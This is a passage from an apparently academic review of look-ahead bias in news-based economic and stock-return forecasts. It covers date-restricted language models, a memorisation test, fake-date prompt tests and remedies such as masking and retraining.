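| Scales or weights from the whole sample | Affected if it weights words or averages newspapers | Affected | Favours the learned index slightly |
| Keywords written with hindsight | Affected | Affected if it takes its vocabulary from such lists | Favours the dictionary |
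| Revised data | Affected through the controls | Affected through the controls and, if tuned, the target | Small; hides gains from both |
| Language model trained on later text | Not affected unless a model wrote the list | Affected if it uses such a model | Favours the learned index |

The routes also differ in how much future information they can carry. A dictionary applies one rule to every month, so hindsight can enter only through the choice of a few words, whereas a large language model can store a separate outcome for each company and date. The British machine-learning models are a mixed case. They took their terms from existing dictionaries, so the newspapers did not influence the choice, but any hindsight in those dictionaries carried over.

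The strength of the evidence against dictionaries therefore depends partly on how recent the learned method is. Word2Vec was retrained each quarter without access to later text, so its lead over the dictionary scores up to 2019 is free of look-ahead bias. A lead that depends on a recent language model needs to be adjusted downward, and researchers have only begun to estimate by how much.

### Models trained only on earlier text

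The most direct way to measure the leak of future information is to train the same model twice, with and without later text. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve language models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web pages collected up to the end of its year.

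Models also need a second stage of training to follow instructions, and the usual examples come from people or recent models that may pass on knowledge from later years. The researchers instead had a language model turn each year's web pages into about 60,000 questions and answers. A script rejected any pair containing words that were not on the source page, apart from common connecting words.

They then had the models label 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the share price. In the clean version, the model trained up to the end of one year labelled the next year's headlines. In the contaminated version, the 2024 model labelled all of them. The researchers used a regression to relate each label to the stock's return the following day. They repeated the exercise with two other families of dated models, PIT and ChronoGPT.

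The second column of the table gives the rise in next-day return, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), for a one-standard-deviation rise in the signal. The third gives the annualised Sharpe ratio of a portfolio that buys stocks with good news and shorts those with bad news. Arrows point from the clean version to the contaminated one.

| Models | Return per standard deviation | Sharpe ratio | Look-ahead premium (t-statistic) |
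|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-trained | 28.3 → 33.0 | 3.20 → 3.65 | 26.4 (10.65) |
| DatedGPT, base | 4.9 → 5.9 | 0.78 → 1.27 | 7.7 (3.13) |
| PIT, base | 29.6 → 32.7 | 3.37 → 3.52 | 40.1 (10.98) |
| PIT, instruction-trained | 5.9 → 9.7 | 0.86 → 1.46 | 12.2 (3.99) |
| ChronoGPT, instruction-trained | 5.8 → 0.0 | 0.59 → 1.22 | 0.0 (1.51) |

For the instruction-trained DatedGPT models, the contaminated signal was 17% stronger than the clean one, which means about 14% of its apparent strength came from using the later model. The clean signal kept most of the predictive power, so hindsight cannot be the main reason language models extract useful signals from headlines.

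The premium in the last column comes from regressing returns on the clean signal and the difference between the two signals, and it measures what the contaminated signal adds to the clean one. Yan and colleagues treat its high t-statistics as the formal evidence of look-ahead bias, but the test would probably reject its null hypothesis even without a leak. The published slopes imply that the two versions' labels had a correlation of only about 0.56. Two imperfect models labeling the same headlines make partly different mistakes, so a second set of labels would add information even if neither model had seen the future. A fairer control would be a second clean model trained on the same years.

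The rise from 28.3 to 33.0 is better evidence of the bias, but it is less precise than it looks from the t-statistics. The gap is 4.7 basis points, and each slope has a standard error of more than 2. Some of the gap may also come from the 2024 model's more recent knowledge of what each company does, rather than from memorized returns. Yan and colleagues argue that better training data are unlikely to explain the gap, because each DatedGPT model had the same amount of text and the PIT models performed about equally well in every year after 2014.

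It is unclear how much of this carries over to other studies. If He's Llama-2 embeddings had the same 14% inflation, their rank correlation with returns would fall from 2.67% to about 2.3%, still about twice the 1.08% of the Loughran-McDonald lists. But larger models can memorize more outcomes than a model with 1.3 billion parameters, so the inflation could be greater.

### Asking a model what it remembers

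Most researchers use a ready-made model that has no comparable version free of future information, so Gao and colleagues designed a test for this case. Their measure, *Lookahead Propensity*, is the probability that the model answers "up" or "down" instead of "unknown" when given only a company and a date, as in the Kodak example. They then regress returns on the model's label for the headline, this measure, and the product of the two. If the label predicts returns better where the model has memorized more outcomes, the coefficient on the product is positive.

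They applied the test to 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023. On average, a one-step improvement in the label, such as from neutral to good, went with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. A one-standard-deviation rise in Lookahead Propensity added 0.067 percentage points to that effect, or about a third. They also used earnings calls to forecast companies' investment two quarters ahead, where the same rise increased the effect by 12%.

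In 2024, after the training data ended, Lookahead Propensity was below 0.0001 for all 7,806 company-days. This is strong evidence that the measure captures stored outcomes. Gao and colleagues also report that the product term was insignificant in 2024, but that adds little because the measure barely varied. The test can show whether a leak exists but does not estimate κ. A positive result could also arise if news moves prices more on heavily reported days, since models store the most about those days.

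### Fake dates

Some researchers try to prevent leaks by instructing the model to ignore everything after the forecast date. Eliseev and Seleznev tested whether such instructions work in one-year-ahead forecasts of US interest rates, inflation and GDP growth.

In their first test, the researchers used one prompt that gives the date as 15 May 2005, supplies the latest interest rate, growth and inflation figures, and includes an instruction to use no other information from after May 2002. A second prompt has the same figures and instruction but gives the date as February 2030. A model that follows this instruction has the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should have the same distribution. The researchers drew 100 forecasts from each prompt for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025. In the second test, the cutoff is the forecast date.

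All three models tested (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed both tests for all three variables, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. With figures from November 2008, the models forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates under the real date than under the fake one. With figures from May 2021, they forecast higher growth under the real date, and their explanations often referred to the recovery from the pandemic. In the second test, Qwen3's explanation of an inflation forecast dated August 2008 mentioned the collapse in oil prices later that year.

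A model can fail these tests without having used the outcome it was forecasting. In the first test, a model that ignores the ban could use events between 2005 and 2008 for a forecast dated November 2008, but a forecaster at that date would also have known about them. Eliseev and Seleznev call the advantage from such background knowledge *context bias*, because the model won't have it when forecasting dates after its training ends. Some models also responded to the date alone. Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season, although the gaps remained large when the researchers matched the months. The tests don't show how much the leak improved accuracy, and a model could pass them by using later information equally under both dates.

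The differences were most visible around the financial crisis and the pandemic, and Gao and colleagues' measure also peaked in 2020. Most of the gains from adding news to output forecasts came in those same episodes. If an index built with a recent language model improves forecasts in a crisis, the gain could come from early warning in the news or from the model's stored knowledge of what followed.

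### Remedies and their costs

*Masking* removes names and other identifying details to prevent a model from linking an article to a known outcome. Chen and colleagues used software to find and hide the names of the eight banks. They still found that news makes estimated risk more severe in crises, but the estimates differed from the unmasked ones by 12–14% in October and November 2008 and by 9–12% in the autumn of 2011. The leak may not account for all of this difference, because masking also hides which banks appear together in an article, and the researchers think this weakened the model's ability to infer links between them. Masking can also miss leaks. For example, an article about a government rescue of a large insurer identifies the event without naming AIG.

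The standard way to keep future information out of vocabularies, topics, weights and scales is to re-estimate them at each date, using only the data available by then. This suits small models, as Araujo and colleagues showed with Word2Vec, but the early estimates rest on little text. Freezing the index, as Ellingsen and colleagues did with their topics, takes less computation and keeps the index's meaning constant, but the index cannot adapt to new subjects.

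Another option is to score forecasts only for dates after the language model's training ended. This removes the leak, and it is practical for company news because a single year has thousands of headlines. Monthly economic data accumulate much more slowly. By the earlier calculation, it takes about 68 months of data for a modest true gain to become statistically significant. For a model with training data up to December 2023, that means waiting until August 2029, when forecasters will already be using other models. The announced end of the training data can also be unreliable, so Eliseev and Seleznev recommend counting from the model's release.

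Training a separate model for each year, on text only up to that year, allows a longer test but takes more computing. Yan and colleagues needed about 2,000 hours on specialised processors for each round of training, and their models are far smaller than most forecasters would want to use. Their first model covers text up to 2013, so the series cannot forecast the 2008 crisis without using later information. For that period, a forecaster still has to rely on a dictionary written beforehand or a simple learned index estimated only on earlier articles.
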